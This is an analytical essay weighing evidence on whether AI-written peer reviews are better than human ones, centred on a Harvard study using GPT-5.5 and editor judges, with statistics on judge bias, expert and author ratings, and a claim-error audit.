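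So an AI judge can be almost unanimous while experts hold the opposite view. Qwen may be a worse judge than GPT-5.5, and literature surveys differ from peer reviews. In the Harvard study, the former editors mostly agreed with the AI judge, which is reassuring. But GPT-5.5's near-perfect consistency alone is not a reason to trust it.

### Rewriting the human reviews

King and Worthington tested more directly whether the judge favored AI writing style. They had an AI rewrite the human reviews in the AI's style and ran the comparison again. If GPT-5.5 had favored Claude's reviews mainly for their style, this should have removed most of Claude's lead. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage but gives no win rate, so the lead may have shrunk.

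Another study, *Judging a Review by its Cover*, gives some idea of how much style can matter by comparing 674 human reviews from two machine learning conferences with 4,044 AI rewrites of them. The rewrites changed the wording but were supposed to keep every judgment and argument. Three graduate students checked a sample of 50 and judged that the two versions gave an author equivalent feedback in 94 percent of their assessments.

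An AI judge then scored the originals and rewrites on 29 measures of substance, such as depth and constructiveness. Ideally, the scores would have stayed the same. Scores on 23 measures shifted by more than chance could explain, and only seven measures met the study's standard for stability. These seven were mostly concrete, such as the number of insights in a review. A second AI judge, from another company, gave the same classification for 24 of the 29 measures.

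Rewriting raised the average score for comprehensiveness by 0.38 on a five-point scale. But it lowered scores on a set of measures that compare a review with a human one. The largest drop was 1.2 points out of ten, for analytical depth.

Style effects of this size are too small to explain all of the AI reviews' lead in the Harvard study, where GPT-5.5 scored them 2.7 points higher on average. The comparison is rough, because the style effects were measured with a smaller judge, GPT-5-mini. But rewriting may have made some human reviews look worse in the Harvard check, in which case Claude's continued lead is less impressive. A fairer check would have a third model rewrite both reviews, so that any damage affects both.

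### Length and polish

King and Worthington also restricted the comparison to pairs of reviews with similar lengths. Turner reports that the AI kept its advantage in these pairs too. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation for the advantage, that the judge favors longer reviews.

Matching reviews on length is also a fairly demanding test for the AI. A longer review may be better because it contains more useful advice, so matching can remove some of the AI's real advantage along with any bias. And if the AI reviews are usually longer, the human reviews that match them will tend to come from the most diligent experts.

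However, two reviews of the same length can differ a lot in how many points they make. *PeerReveal* (2026), a study of how to detect AI reviews, breaks 5,430 peer reviews into separate points. The table shows the average number of points per review.

| | Evaluations | Constructive suggestions | Requests for clarification and similar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI review | 18.3 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 26.4 |
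| Human review | 6.9 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 18.2 |
| Human review rewritten by AI | 8.5 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 16.8 |

The rewritten reviews make about as many points as the human ones and far fewer than the AI ones. If the Harvard reviews are similar, Claude's reviews still made many more points than the human reviews in the style check, and GPT-5.5 may have preferred them for that reason. This preference is legitimate if the points are good, since rapidPeer asks reviewers to be comprehensive.

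The human reviews in the table contain more constructive suggestions, which an author preparing a revision needs most. Human reviews may not have this advantage in the Harvard study, because rapidPeer's instructions ask for constructive advice and Claude received the same instructions in the matched condition.

The effect of polish is harder to isolate than the effect of length. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested how polish affects AI reviewers. They gave a language model a paper and an AI review of it, and had the model rewrite the paper without improving the science. The AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Because the rewriting model had seen the criticisms, it could address some of them cosmetically, so the test measured more than a simple improvement in style. Still, the AI reviewers gave extra credit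 for cosmetic changes, and a judge built in the same way might do so too.

### Generic comments and the missing manuscript

King and Worthington's other worry was that the judge would overrate reviews that are fluent but generic.

Some AI models write much more generic reviews than others. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by Meta's Llama contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", although the prompt did not ask for a verdict on publication. Such phrases appeared in 16 of 50 reviews by OpenAI's GPT and 44 of 192 by human reviewers. GPT also referred to particular figures, tables and equations much more often than the human reviewers did, while Llama rarely did.

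Better models still repeat stock phrases. Baumann and colleagues generated new AI reviews of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1 percent. They also found that many of the questions would apply to any paper, although a stock phrase can introduce a specific question.

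Without the manuscript, GPT-5.5 could not easily notice such problems. A comment like "the authors should test whether the result depends on the choice of control variables" may seem excellent to a judge that doesn't know the paper already has that test on page 20. But Dolan reports that in the later check with the full manuscript, the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

A judge that has the manuscript may still use it poorly. In *LitReview Arena*, the AI judge agreed moderately with experts about whether a draft covered the right literature, but it struggled to tell good analysis from plausible false statements. *BenGER* (2026), a study of AI on German legal problems, found a similar weakness that was worse for AI text. The AI judge's scores for a correct result had a correlation of 0.76 with human reviewers' scores when a person had written the solution, and 0.62 when a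 model had.

A less reliable judge is not necessarily biased. In *BenGER*, the AI judge's average score was almost identical to the human average. But the drop suggests that GPT-5.5 may have been least reliable when checking Claude's claims, and the claim audit is better evidence on that point.

### Knowledge of later research

Hindsight is a different problem because it could unfairly improve the AI review. If Claude's training data included research that appeared after the draft, GPT-5.5's may have too. GPT-5.5 might then rate a suggestion that has since become standard practice more highly than any reader would have in 2019.

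If hindsight explained the AI's success, its matched reviews should do much better on older papers, because researchers have had years to publish related work since a 2019 draft and almost no time since a 2026 one.

King and Worthington split the scores by year. Claude's reviews averaged 8.2 for papers up to 2022 and 8.1 for those from 2025 and 2026. Human reviews averaged 6.0 overall, and King and Worthington say the quality of these reviews did not change over time. Claude therefore led by about 2.2 points on the older papers and 2.1 on the newest, so hindsight seems to explain very little of its lead.

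The split does not test the tuned condition, in which a web search about a 2020 draft might find the published article, including the changes its reviewers had asked for. This could have contributed to Claude's perfect record on sources in that condition, but it can't explain the matched reviews' lead.

### What Claude and GPT-5.5 may have in common

These checks make it unlikely that prose style, length, the missing manuscript or hindsight alone produced the result. But they don't change which points Claude made or which points GPT-5.5 treats as important. AI companies train their models on much of the same public text and with similar methods, so the two models may favor the same points.

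Baumann and colleagues have the best evidence that AI models judge papers similarly. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other, but at only 0.15 with human scores. (In the meta-analysis that Aczel and colleagues cite, the average correlation between two human reviewers was 0.34.) AI reviews of the same paper were also more similar in content and wording than human reviews, averaging 0.88 against 0.81, where 1 is the maximum. The difference grew when the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions, so stock phrases in the summaries don't fully explain it.

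Li cites this research as an argument against using an AI judge. It supports Li's premise, but Baumann and colleagues studied AI reviewers of papers, not AI judges of reviews. Agreement can also mean that both models are right, just as two good doctors will often make the same diagnosis.

Baumann and colleagues offer one reason to doubt this. When they compared an accepted paper with a rejected one, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper 82 percent of the time, and the average AI score was higher for it 71 percent of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people wrote most of the reviews that the conference used to make its decisions, so the human scores had more influence on those decisions than the AI scores did.

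Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, found a more specific habit that recent GPT and Claude models share. Across 2,000 papers from four conferences, these models took about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, compared with 8.4 percent for human reviewers. The human reviewers mostly criticized presentation and the core idea, while the models criticized technical details in the appendix that were not central to the paper.

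Suppose Claude lists fifteen such details and a human expert writes two pages on why the central argument fails. GPT-5.5 might have listed much the same details itself, so it could easily find Claude's review thorough and the expert's incomplete, though an author might disagree. Having an AI rewrite the expert's review would not help, because it would still contain one big objection. Giving GPT-5.5 the manuscript would not help either, because the fifteen details really are in it.

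A shared taste like this probably exaggerates Claude's lead, but it seems less likely to explain all of it, since human editors also tended to prefer the AI reviews.

### Separating shared taste from quality

The style check changed the prose of the human review but kept its substance. An equally useful experiment would keep Claude's prose and replace one of its correct criticisms with a plausible false one, then two, then five, to see when GPT-5.5 switches to the human review. A switch after two or three would show that its choices depend on substance. If it still chose a review full of errors, the original 132 wins would be weak evidence that Claude's reviews were better.

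That would be cheap, but it would only test whether GPT-5.5 can recognise bad points. Finding out whether it overvalues Claude's good ones requires asking specialists. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. CMU, the university behind a related reviewing tool, explains that the experts judged each item separately because overall scores don't show whether an AI's criticisms are useful.

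For the Harvard reviews, the procedure could go like this:

1. A model splits each human and AI review into separate points and rewrites all of them in one plain style.
2. Specialists who have read the manuscript rate each point for correctness and importance, without knowing where it came from.
3. GPT-5.5 rates the same points in the same way.

The researchers could then fit a simple equation:

*J* = *a* + *bE* + *cA*

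Here *J* is GPT-5.5's rating of a point, *E* is the specialists' rating, and *A* is 1 if the point came from Claude and 0 if it came from a person. The number *c* is how much higher GPT-5.5 rates Claude's points than human points that the specialists rated equally. A value close to zero means that GPT-5.5 has no particular preference for Claude's choice of points, and a large value means that some of Claude's wins reflect such a preference.

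This would be a lot of work, because at the rates in *PeerReveal*, a pair of reviews contains about 45 points, so 30 pairs would contain more than 1,300. A model could reduce the number by merging points that both reviews make. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that GPT-5.4 agreed with experts 92.7 percent of the time about whether two points were similar, and that models from three companies did about equally well at this narrow task.

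Noise in the ratings can also make *c* positive, even if the judge is unbiased. Specialists disagree with each other, so one specialist's rating is a noisy measure of how good a point is. If Claude's points really are better, the label "from Claude" carries information about quality that the rating missed. Several specialists would have to rate each point before anyone could confidently call the bonus a bias.

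## What editors, authors and field experts preferred

King and Worthington ran a small test with human judges to see whether GPT-5.5's preference is peculiar to AI models. Three former editors of leading scholarly journals each compared ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews, shown side by side without their sources. Working separately, the editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, or 87 percent.

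Turner reports that the editors did not know that one review in each pair came from an AI model. This is better than telling them and hiding only which review it was, because editors who aren't looking for AI writing have less reason to favor or penalize it. Some may have guessed anyway, since most academics had read a lot of AI prose by 2026.

According to Jones, the editors and GPT-5.5 used the same rapidPeer criteria. The editors therefore picked the review that would help an author more, which was slightly unusual for them because they had spent years using reviews to decide what to publish.

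### How much 26 out of 30 can show

Editors choosing at random would pick the AI review at least 26 times out of 30 only about once in 34,000 tries, so these editors almost certainly had a real preference. The strength of that preference is much less clear. If all 30 judgments were independent, the 95 percent range for the editors' true rate of choosing the AI review would be about 70 to 95 percent.

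The three editors' judgments probably aren't independent, because they seem to have read the same ten pairs of reviews. Jones writes that the three editors reviewed "10 randomly selected review pairs", and Dolan uses almost the same words. EconoTimes writes that they each assessed ten, which could also mean three different sets, though a shared set is the more natural reading.

With a shared set, one unusually poor human review could lose three times. A standard correction works out how many independent judgments the 30 are worth:

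*n* = 30 / (1 + 2*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between two editors' votes on the same pair, and the 2 is there because each vote has two companions.

| Correlation between editors' votes | Independent judgments the 30 are worth | 95 percent range for choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70–95% |
| 0.3 | 19 | 65–96% |
| 1 | 10 | 56–97% |

The range stays above 50 percent even in the last row, which is too pessimistic because the editors can't have agreed on everything. If the editors all judged the same ten pairs, they unanimously preferred the AI review on at least six, since only four votes went to human reviews. A majority would have preferred the human review on at most two.

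Three editors are also a small sample. The 26 votes could be divided 9, 9 and 8 among them, or 10, 10 and 6. In the second case, the editors had rather different ideas of a good review, and a fourth might well have split their votes evenly.

The editors' preference for AI reviews was weaker than GPT-5.5's. If the editors' true rate of preferring the AI review had been 99 percent, the chance of their giving human reviews four or more votes would have been about 1 in 4,500. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 exaggerated the AI's lead, because people vote less consistently than GPT-5.5, and inconsistent voting pulls any preference towards 50 percent. But the editors' figure is the better estimate of how often a person would prefer the AI review, even though its range is wide.

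### Editors who had not read the papers

Li objects that the editors hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would, so they couldn't really assess the scientific depth of the reviews. EconoTimes goes further and reports that the editors hadn't read the manuscripts. Erz credits Per Engzell and others with finding strong indications, in the study and its appendix, that the editors were not specialists in the papers' subjects.

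Suppose a reviewer writes that too few people answered the author's survey to support the conclusion. An editor can see that the comment is clear, specific and relevant. Only someone who has read the paper knows that the author already compared the people who answered with those who didn't, and found little difference. A specialist would have to judge whether researchers in that field would normally accept such a comparison.

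The complaint about expertise is almost certainly right for at least some of the pairs, because rapidPeer takes papers from across the social sciences and three people can't be specialists in every topic. Random selection stopped King and Worthington from choosing pairs that favored the AI, but it also made matching papers to editors nearly impossible.

Comparing reports on papers outside their own speciality is a large part of editors' work, but at a journal they have usually at least looked at the paper.

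Two of King and Worthington's other tests answer part of the objection. GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI reviews when it had the full manuscripts, and in the claim audit the AI reviews contained fewer false statements than the human ones. So the editors were probably not choosing reviews that were well written but wrong. However, a review can be entirely accurate and still miss a paper's real problems, and neither test measured whether a specialist would consider the AI's points important. Assessing that requires studies in which the judges knew more.

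### Scientists judging one criticism at a time

The most careful of these is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. Its 45 scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers, 73 from *Nature Communications* and the rest from *Nature* and other sister journals. Each scientist worked on papers in their own subfield. The papers came from the physical, biological and health sciences, so most fell outside rapidPeer's subjects.

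For each criticism, the scientist answered up to three questions:

1. Is it correct, meaning that the problem really exists in the paper?
2. If so, is it significant, marginal or not worth including?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

The human reviews were the journals' published first-round reports. The AI reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. All three could open the manuscript, the supplementary files and the authors' code.

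On a composite of the three answers, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2 percent, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). Claude and Gemini did not differ significantly from the top-rated human, and all three models scored higher than the lowest-rated human on every question.

The top-rated human is a demanding opponent. The researchers identified this person from the scientists' ratings, so GPT-5.2 had to beat the best of about three reviewers each time. If all four had been equally good, GPT-5.2 would have come first on roughly a quarter of the papers. On CMU's page about the same project, GPT-5.2 matches or exceeds the top-rated human on 48.6 percent of papers when the comparison covers the full review. (That figure includes ties, so it isn't strictly comparable with a quarter.)

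However, the study's design helped the AI by limiting it to five criticisms per paper and by averaging scores per criticism. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. A person who makes three excellent points and then lists six typos gets a low average, even though the extra comments do the paper's author no harm. This may be why GPT-5.2's lead looks clearer for individual criticisms than for whole reviews.

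The other feature is the format of the AI reviews, which presented each criticism as a claim followed by supporting quotations from the paper, the code or outside references, with comments. The human reviewers wrote ordinary prose for an editor, and nobody had asked them to document every remark, so the question about evidence favoured the AI reviewers, who had instructions to do so. The format could also have let a scientist recognise the AI's criticisms at a glance.

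However, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. Most of their mistakes came from lacking knowledge of a subfield's standard methods, losing track of material spread over a long paper and its supplements, or treating small issues as serious. An editor from another field would be unlikely to notice the first kind of mistake.

The researchers also looked at whether reviewers raised the same problems. One AI reviewer raised 27.1 percent of the points that a given human reviewer made, and a second human raised 25.8 percent. About a quarter of the AI's points were not raised by any human reviewer. The AI reviewers overlapped with each other far more than the human reviewers did, in 21 percent of cross-reviewer pairs compared with 3 percent. An author who already has one AI review would probably learn more from a person than from a second AI model.

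### Authors who received both kinds

Authors know their papers best, but they also have a stake in the reviews. The two largest groups of authors to judge AI reviews came to opposite conclusions.

The bigger group took part in an experiment at AAAI-26, a leading AI conference whose reviewing ran from August to November 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review received a clearly labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, using a code interpreter to test calculations and web search to find earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

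Authors and members of the programme committee could fill in a survey about each review, human or AI, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria. The table gives the eight differences that Biswas and colleagues report in their text, with a plus sign where the AI scored higher.

| Criterion | AI compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
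| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points nobody had considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting better research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

The gaps were larger among authors than among committee members. Of the committee members, 49.4 percent agreed that the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0 percent disagreed. Almost as many, 46.6 percent, agreed that it had found something a human would have struggled to catch. Only 13.8 percent said it had changed their view of the paper, though most respondents found the review useful.

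Only 2,009 of the survey's 5,834 responses concern AI reviews, and authors wrote 575 of those, or about one for every 40 papers. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people chose whether to respond, and those who rated an AI review may have felt unusually strongly about it.

The AI reviews also had an advantage unrelated to their quality. They contained no score or recommendation, so an author whose paper was rejected could blame the human reviewers but hardly the AI. Biswas and colleagues compared the thoroughness ratings separately for accepted and rejected papers, and the AI reviews were rated higher in both groups. Resentment may therefore have widened the gap, but it can't fully explain it.

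In *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026) found the opposite. They approached 408 authors whose papers had been through Review Commons, a service that arranges peer review of life-science preprints without deciding whether to publish them. Of these, 109 rated their old human reviews and a new AI review from qed, a commercial product. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the human reviews higher for being critical, detailed, constructive, insightful and evidence-based, and rated the two about equally for clarity and politeness.

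Like rapidPeer's reviewers, Review Commons reviewers don't have to decide whether a paper suits a particular journal, so this result is more relevant to the Harvard study than most. But the authors compared one AI review with the combined comments of typically three people, who would naturally cover more ground and have more chances to say something insightful. The authors also knew which review came from the AI, and qed displayed its findings as a tree of claims and gaps instead of a normal report.

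Lemberger and colleagues had interests on both sides, since Lemberger manages Review Commons, and Mastboim and Rechavi are founders of qed. They presumably were not hoping for qed to lose, which makes its loss a little more believable. They treat the survey as too small to give more than a general impression.

The authors preferred human reviews, but when asked how they would like to use AI reviews, they clearly favoured checking their own manuscripts before submission. That is roughly what rapidPeer is for, and it is the use that King and Worthington tested. The authors showed very little interest in a journal that relied mainly on AI reviews, even one with a human editor in charge.

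Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally don't find AI reviews better. That fits Lemberger and colleagues' survey but not the one from AAAI-26, which Li also cites. Li has a good reason for discounting the AAAI result, because the conference didn't require authors to answer the AI review point by point. Authors may welcome 30 minor comments if they can ignore 25 of them, but they would be miserable if an editor expected a written reply to each. rapidPeer doesn't require replies either, so this objection matters more for journals than for the Harvard result.

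### Editors and reviewers at medical journals

In *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), two editors scored AI and human reviews of 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal, which had accepted half and rejected half. The journal had received 77 human reviews of these manuscripts, and the researchers generated 41 more with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, using one standard prompt. Before the editors scored the reviews, two people who knew the origin of each one rewrote all 118 to a common template, removing bullet points and other signs of AI writing.

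The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. Zancanaro and colleagues report that the AI led significantly in five of seven areas: focus, balance, suggestions, precision and conclusiveness. By their own threshold, the AI also led significantly in a sixth area, understanding the manuscript. The p-value there was 0.031, lower than the 0.043 for conclusiveness, which they count as significant. The AI and human reviews tied only on politeness.

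This is the closest parallel to the Harvard editors' test, and the result was in the same direction. The template also makes it unlikely that the editors favored the AI reviews just for how they looked. But the scale had only three steps per area, and the researchers never checked how well the two editors agreed. They also don't say in their methods whether the editors read the manuscripts. Li's objection may also apply here.

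The researchers mainly wanted to know whether reviewers agreed with the journal's final decision. The AI's recommendation matched it for 27 of 40 papers (67.5 percent), and the majority view of the human reviewers matched it for 23 of the 32 papers without a tied vote (71.9 percent). Flipping a coin would give 50 percent on average. Zancanaro and colleagues conclude that the AI is "non-inferior", but with so few papers, a human lead of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected. The human reviewers also had an advantage because the editors had read their reports before deciding.

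In another medical comparison, as summarised by King and Worthington, Rajakumar and colleagues looked at 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied substantive points than ChatGPT did. In the Harvard study, by contrast, breadth of coverage was one of the AI's main strengths.

AI products with the same name can behave very differently in different studies, so a result for "ChatGPT" in one study doesn't transfer to the next. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* covers 300 manuscripts sent to ophthalmology journals. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73 percent of them, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2 percent. An editor would learn almost nothing from a reviewer who rejects so few papers. In the cardiology study, the AI reviews recommended rejection 41 percent of the time, slightly more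 often than the human reviews did. The models may have improved, or the prompt may have been better.

### Agreement with paid experts

The Unjournal's experts are the nearest equivalent in social science to rapidPeer's reviewers. The organisation pays researchers to evaluate working papers and publishes everything they write. In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) planned to have OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro evaluate the same papers under the same criteria, such as the strength of the evidence and the rigour of the methods. *Just Ask the Model* gives results for 60 papers in economics and social science. With a single prompt, GPT-5 Pro's ranking of the papers by overall quality agreed with the experts' rankings at least as well as the experts agreed with each other.

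Matching the experts' agreement with each other puts GPT-5 Pro on a par with one more expert, but well short of an ideal judge. Suppose that each expert's rating is the paper's true quality plus that expert's own random error, and that two experts' ratings have a correlation of *r*. A rater who made no errors would then have a correlation of √*r* with any one expert. If *r* were 0.34, the average for peer reviewers in the meta-analysis that Aczel and colleagues cite, this perfect rater would reach 0.58.

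The experts' published evaluations may have been in GPT-5 Pro's training data. Reinstein and colleagues planned a second phase to rule this out, using papers whose human evaluations were not yet public.

This evidence differs from the Harvard study's because nobody compared the written advice. A reviewer could rank 60 papers sensibly without giving their authors any useful advice. But ranking matters for publication decisions, which King and Worthington left out, and here the AI looks about as good as a person, but not better.

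*Rubrics, Not Vibes* (2026) also measured agreement, in a much larger comparison. Booeshaghi, Luebbert and Pachter used a system called OpenEval to extract nearly two million claims from 16,087 manuscripts at the biology journal *eLife*. When the AI and the human reviewers assessed the same result, they agreed 81 percent of the time and flatly disagreed only 0.7 percent of the time. High agreement is easier to achieve if most results are sound. For example, two reviewers who each approved nine results in ten at random would agree 82 percent of the time.

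On average, the AI assessed 92.8 percent of the claims in a manuscript, compared with 68.1 percent for the human reviewers. Agreement was lowest on claims based on inference or speculation, where a reviewer has to use judgment instead of checking data or a citation.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Judge | AI reviewer | Field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | 3 former editors, blinded, without the manuscripts | Claude Opus 4.8 | Social science | AI preferred in 26 of 30 judgments |
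| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | 45 scientists in matching subfields | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro | Physical, biological and health sciences | GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers |
| Biswas and colleagues | Authors and committee members, not blinded | Multi-stage system from 2025 | AI research | AI ahead on 6 of 9 criteria |
| Lemberger and colleagues | 109 authors, not blinded | qed 1.0 | Life sciences | Humans ahead on 5 of 7 features, level on 2 |
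| *BMJ Open* comparison | Comparison of the points raised | ChatGPT | Medicine | Human points more detailed and varied |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | 2 editors, blinded | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, one prompt | Cardiology | AI ahead on 5 of 7 areas by the researchers' count |
| *Just Ask the Model* | Agreement with paid experts' ratings | GPT-5 Pro, one prompt | Economics and social science | AI agreed with experts as well as they did with each other |

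Better models probably explain much of why the AI lost in older studies and wins now. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5, which only matched the top-rated human in the *Nature* study, and the rejection rates in ophthalmology look like those of a weak model. But model age can't explain everything, because the AAAI system also dates from 2025 and authors responded well to its reviews.

Good engineering probably helps a given model, but it doesn't seem to separate the studies where AI won from those where it lost. Biswas and colleagues found that their multi-stage system detected planted weaknesses in papers much better than a simple prompt did, and they argue that just asking a model for a review doesn't produce a good one. But the AI in the cardiology study won with one prompt, while qed, a purpose-built product, lost. In the Harvard study, a single set of instructions written for professors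 was enough for a large lead with the AI judge.

The human reviewers also varied widely. AAAI-26 needed a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous year's, and Biswas and colleagues mention the pressure to recruit less experienced reviewers. An AI can outperform such reviewers more easily than it can outperform three experienced biologists combined, which helps explain why the two surveys of authors differ. Reviewer inexperience doesn't explain the Harvard result, though, because rapidPeer's human reviewers were unusually good and the editors still preferred the AI.

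The pattern among the judges is more worrying for King and Worthington. The AI did best with editors who compared finished reports. Specialists and authors mostly praised it for the same things, such as thoroughness and finding technical errors, but they also found faults that a reader without the paper would miss. The scientists in the *Nature* study complained that the AI didn't know subfield conventions and fussed over minor issues. The AAAI respondents also complained about minor issues, and Li notes that weak judgment of the big picture was among the most common criticisms in their written comments. In Lemberger and colleagues' study, authors thought that the human reviewers understood their research better.

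So the 87 percent may well be too high as an estimate of what specialists would prefer, though it's hard to say by how much. The *Nature* study suggests that a specialist might still choose the AI review about half the time against the best of three human reviewers, and more often against a typical one. That study used a model older than Claude Opus 4.8. I would guess that specialists would still prefer the AI reviews, but by a smaller margin than the editors did.

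King and Worthington are well placed to find out, because rapidPeer already surveys its authors. They could send each author the AI review and the human review in the same format, without labels, and ask which was more useful. The test would work best on new submissions, before authors have seen either review, because they would remember a human review they had already read. About 50 answers would be enough to estimate a preference of around 85 percent to within ten points. Collecting them would take about three years at rapidPeer's usual pace, but a larger university or a journal could do it in a few months.

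## How many claims in the reviews were wrong

In the claim audit, King and Worthington checked individual statements from the reviews against the manuscripts. The human reviewers were wrong almost three times as often as Claude.

### How the audit worked

新智元 describes the procedure, which went roughly like this:

1. The researchers split each review into separate claims about the paper.
2. They hid whether a claim came from a person or from Claude.
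3. A language model compared each claim with the manuscript.
4. The model marked a claim as incorrect only if the manuscript contained direct evidence against it.

For example, if a reviewer writes that the author ran no robustness checks (repeats of an analysis under different assumptions) when Section 5 describes several, that claim is incorrect. But a claim that the theory will bore economists can't be checked against the manuscript. EconoTimes reports that such unverifiable claims stayed in the totals but did not count as errors.

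| | Human reviews | AI reviews, matched condition |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of claims | 956 | 1,039 |
| Marked incorrect | 152 | 57 |
| Error rate | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Reviews with at least one incorrect claim | 64.2% | 37.1% |

Dividing 5.5 by 15.9 gives 0.345, the "about a third" that King and Worthington report. 新智元 reports the same counts for the first version as EconoTimes does for the revision.

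The gap is too large to be due to chance. If every assessment were independent, the 95 percent range for Claude's error rate would be from about a quarter to just under half of the human rate. Claims from the same review aren't independent, so the true range is somewhat wider. But the comparison of whole reviews also favours Claude, by 27 percentage points.

Most of these well-regarded experts got something wrong about the paper they had read, so a few careless reviewers can't explain the errors either. Of the 134 human reviews, 64 percent contained at least one error, close to the roughly 68 percent expected if the 152 errors had been spread among them at random.

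### Assessments and distinct claims

According to EconoTimes, the 1,039 assessments of Claude's claims covered 959 distinct claims, so the checker must have assessed some more than once.

The likely reason is that ten of the AI reviews belong to two pairs each. If the audit went pair by pair, it checked their claims twice. The 80 repeat assessments would then be eight per review, close to the average of 7.7 distinct claims per AI review. Each human review belongs to only one pair, so the human figures shouldn't contain such repeats.

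This makes little difference to the result. At most 57 distinct AI claims were marked incorrect, so the error rate among distinct claims is at most 57 out of 959, or 5.9 percent. But Claude did not make 1,039 claims.

The human reviews contributed slightly fewer claims each (7.1) than Claude's did, so Claude's low rate of wrong claims was not due to saying less. Both figures look small for reviews of about two pages, which usually make many more points. The audit probably left out suggestions and questions, which are neither true nor false.

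### Whether the checker was fair

The checker was a language model too, so King and Worthington tested it in two ways. In one test, they inserted 258 false statements into the reviews, each made by changing a few words so that the meaning was reversed. The checker caught all of them and did not wrongly reject any of an equal number of true statements. (The study has 134 human reviews and 124 matched AI reviews, which also makes 258, so they probably planted one in each.)

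This is a good result, but a reversed statement is about as clear an error as a reviewer could make. Real mistakes are often partly true. For example, a reviewer may say that the author "ignores" a problem the author discusses in one sentence of a footnote, and two careful people could disagree about whether the claim is false.

In the other test, which used real claims, someone rechecked 90 of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with 87. The other three were all claims by Claude that the model had wrongly marked as incorrect, so correcting them would widen Claude's lead.

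If the ninety verdicts were a random sample, only about seven would have been on claims from human reviews marked incorrect, the verdicts that matter most here. Even if all seven were right, the checker could still be wrong about four in ten verdicts of this kind. In that case, the human error rate would still be 9.4 percent, well above Claude's.

Splitting the reviews into claims could also have made the human reviewers seem wrong more often than they were. For example, a professor might write "no robustness checks!" to mean that none of the checks addresses the main worry. Read apart from the rest of the review, the remark says that the paper has no robustness checks at all, which is false if Section 5 contains some. Claude tends to write in full sentences, so its claims are more likely to keep their meaning when separated. A person rechecking the verdict would also miss the problem unless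 they went back to the original review.

But misreadings like this could explain the whole gap only if they made up about 100 of the 152 human errors, which seems far too many. More likely, they exaggerate the gap a little.

### True claims that don't help

The audit is a good test of whether a review is grounded in the manuscript, but it doesn't test whether the comments are generic. A comment like "The paper would benefit from a clearer discussion of its limitations" fits nearly any paper, and hardly any manuscript contains evidence against it.

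A correct claim can also be trivial, so the reviewer with the higher error rate can be much more useful. One reviewer might correctly note that the sample has 2,000 people and that Figure 2 lacks a label, which helps the author very little. Another might find the paper's fatal flaw but cite the wrong table for it.

Unverifiable claims count toward the total, so a reviewer can lower their error rate by being vague. A reviewer who makes ten checkable claims and gets two wrong has an error rate of 20 percent, and adding ten vague remarks cuts it to 10 percent.

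The number of unverifiable claims on each side would show whether this helped Claude, but only an extreme difference would remove the gap. For Claude and the human reviewers to have the same error rate among checkable claims, about two-thirds of the assessments of Claude's claims would have to be "unverifiable", and none of the assessments of the human reviewers' claims.

The more serious limitation is that checking a review against the manuscript can't expose mistakes about anything outside it. For example, a reviewer might say that nobody in the field accepts a statistical method that is in fact standard, or that the main finding is already well known when it isn't. The manuscript may contain no evidence either way, so neither claim would count as an error, although either could cause the author months of pointless work.

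Claude may make more of these mistakes than the audit could detect. In the *Nature* study, the AI reviewers' criticisms were less often correct than the top-rated human's, partly because the models didn't know a subfield's usual methods. The Harvard checker mostly tested whether the reviewer had read the paper accurately, which is easier for a model with the full text in front of it than for a person trying to remember earlier pages while writing about later ones.

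### The check for fabricated sources

According to 新智元, the tuned reviews cited 651 works with a DOI or preprint number, which are permanent identifiers for research papers. In a separate check, the researchers looked up each work in databases and found that all of them existed.

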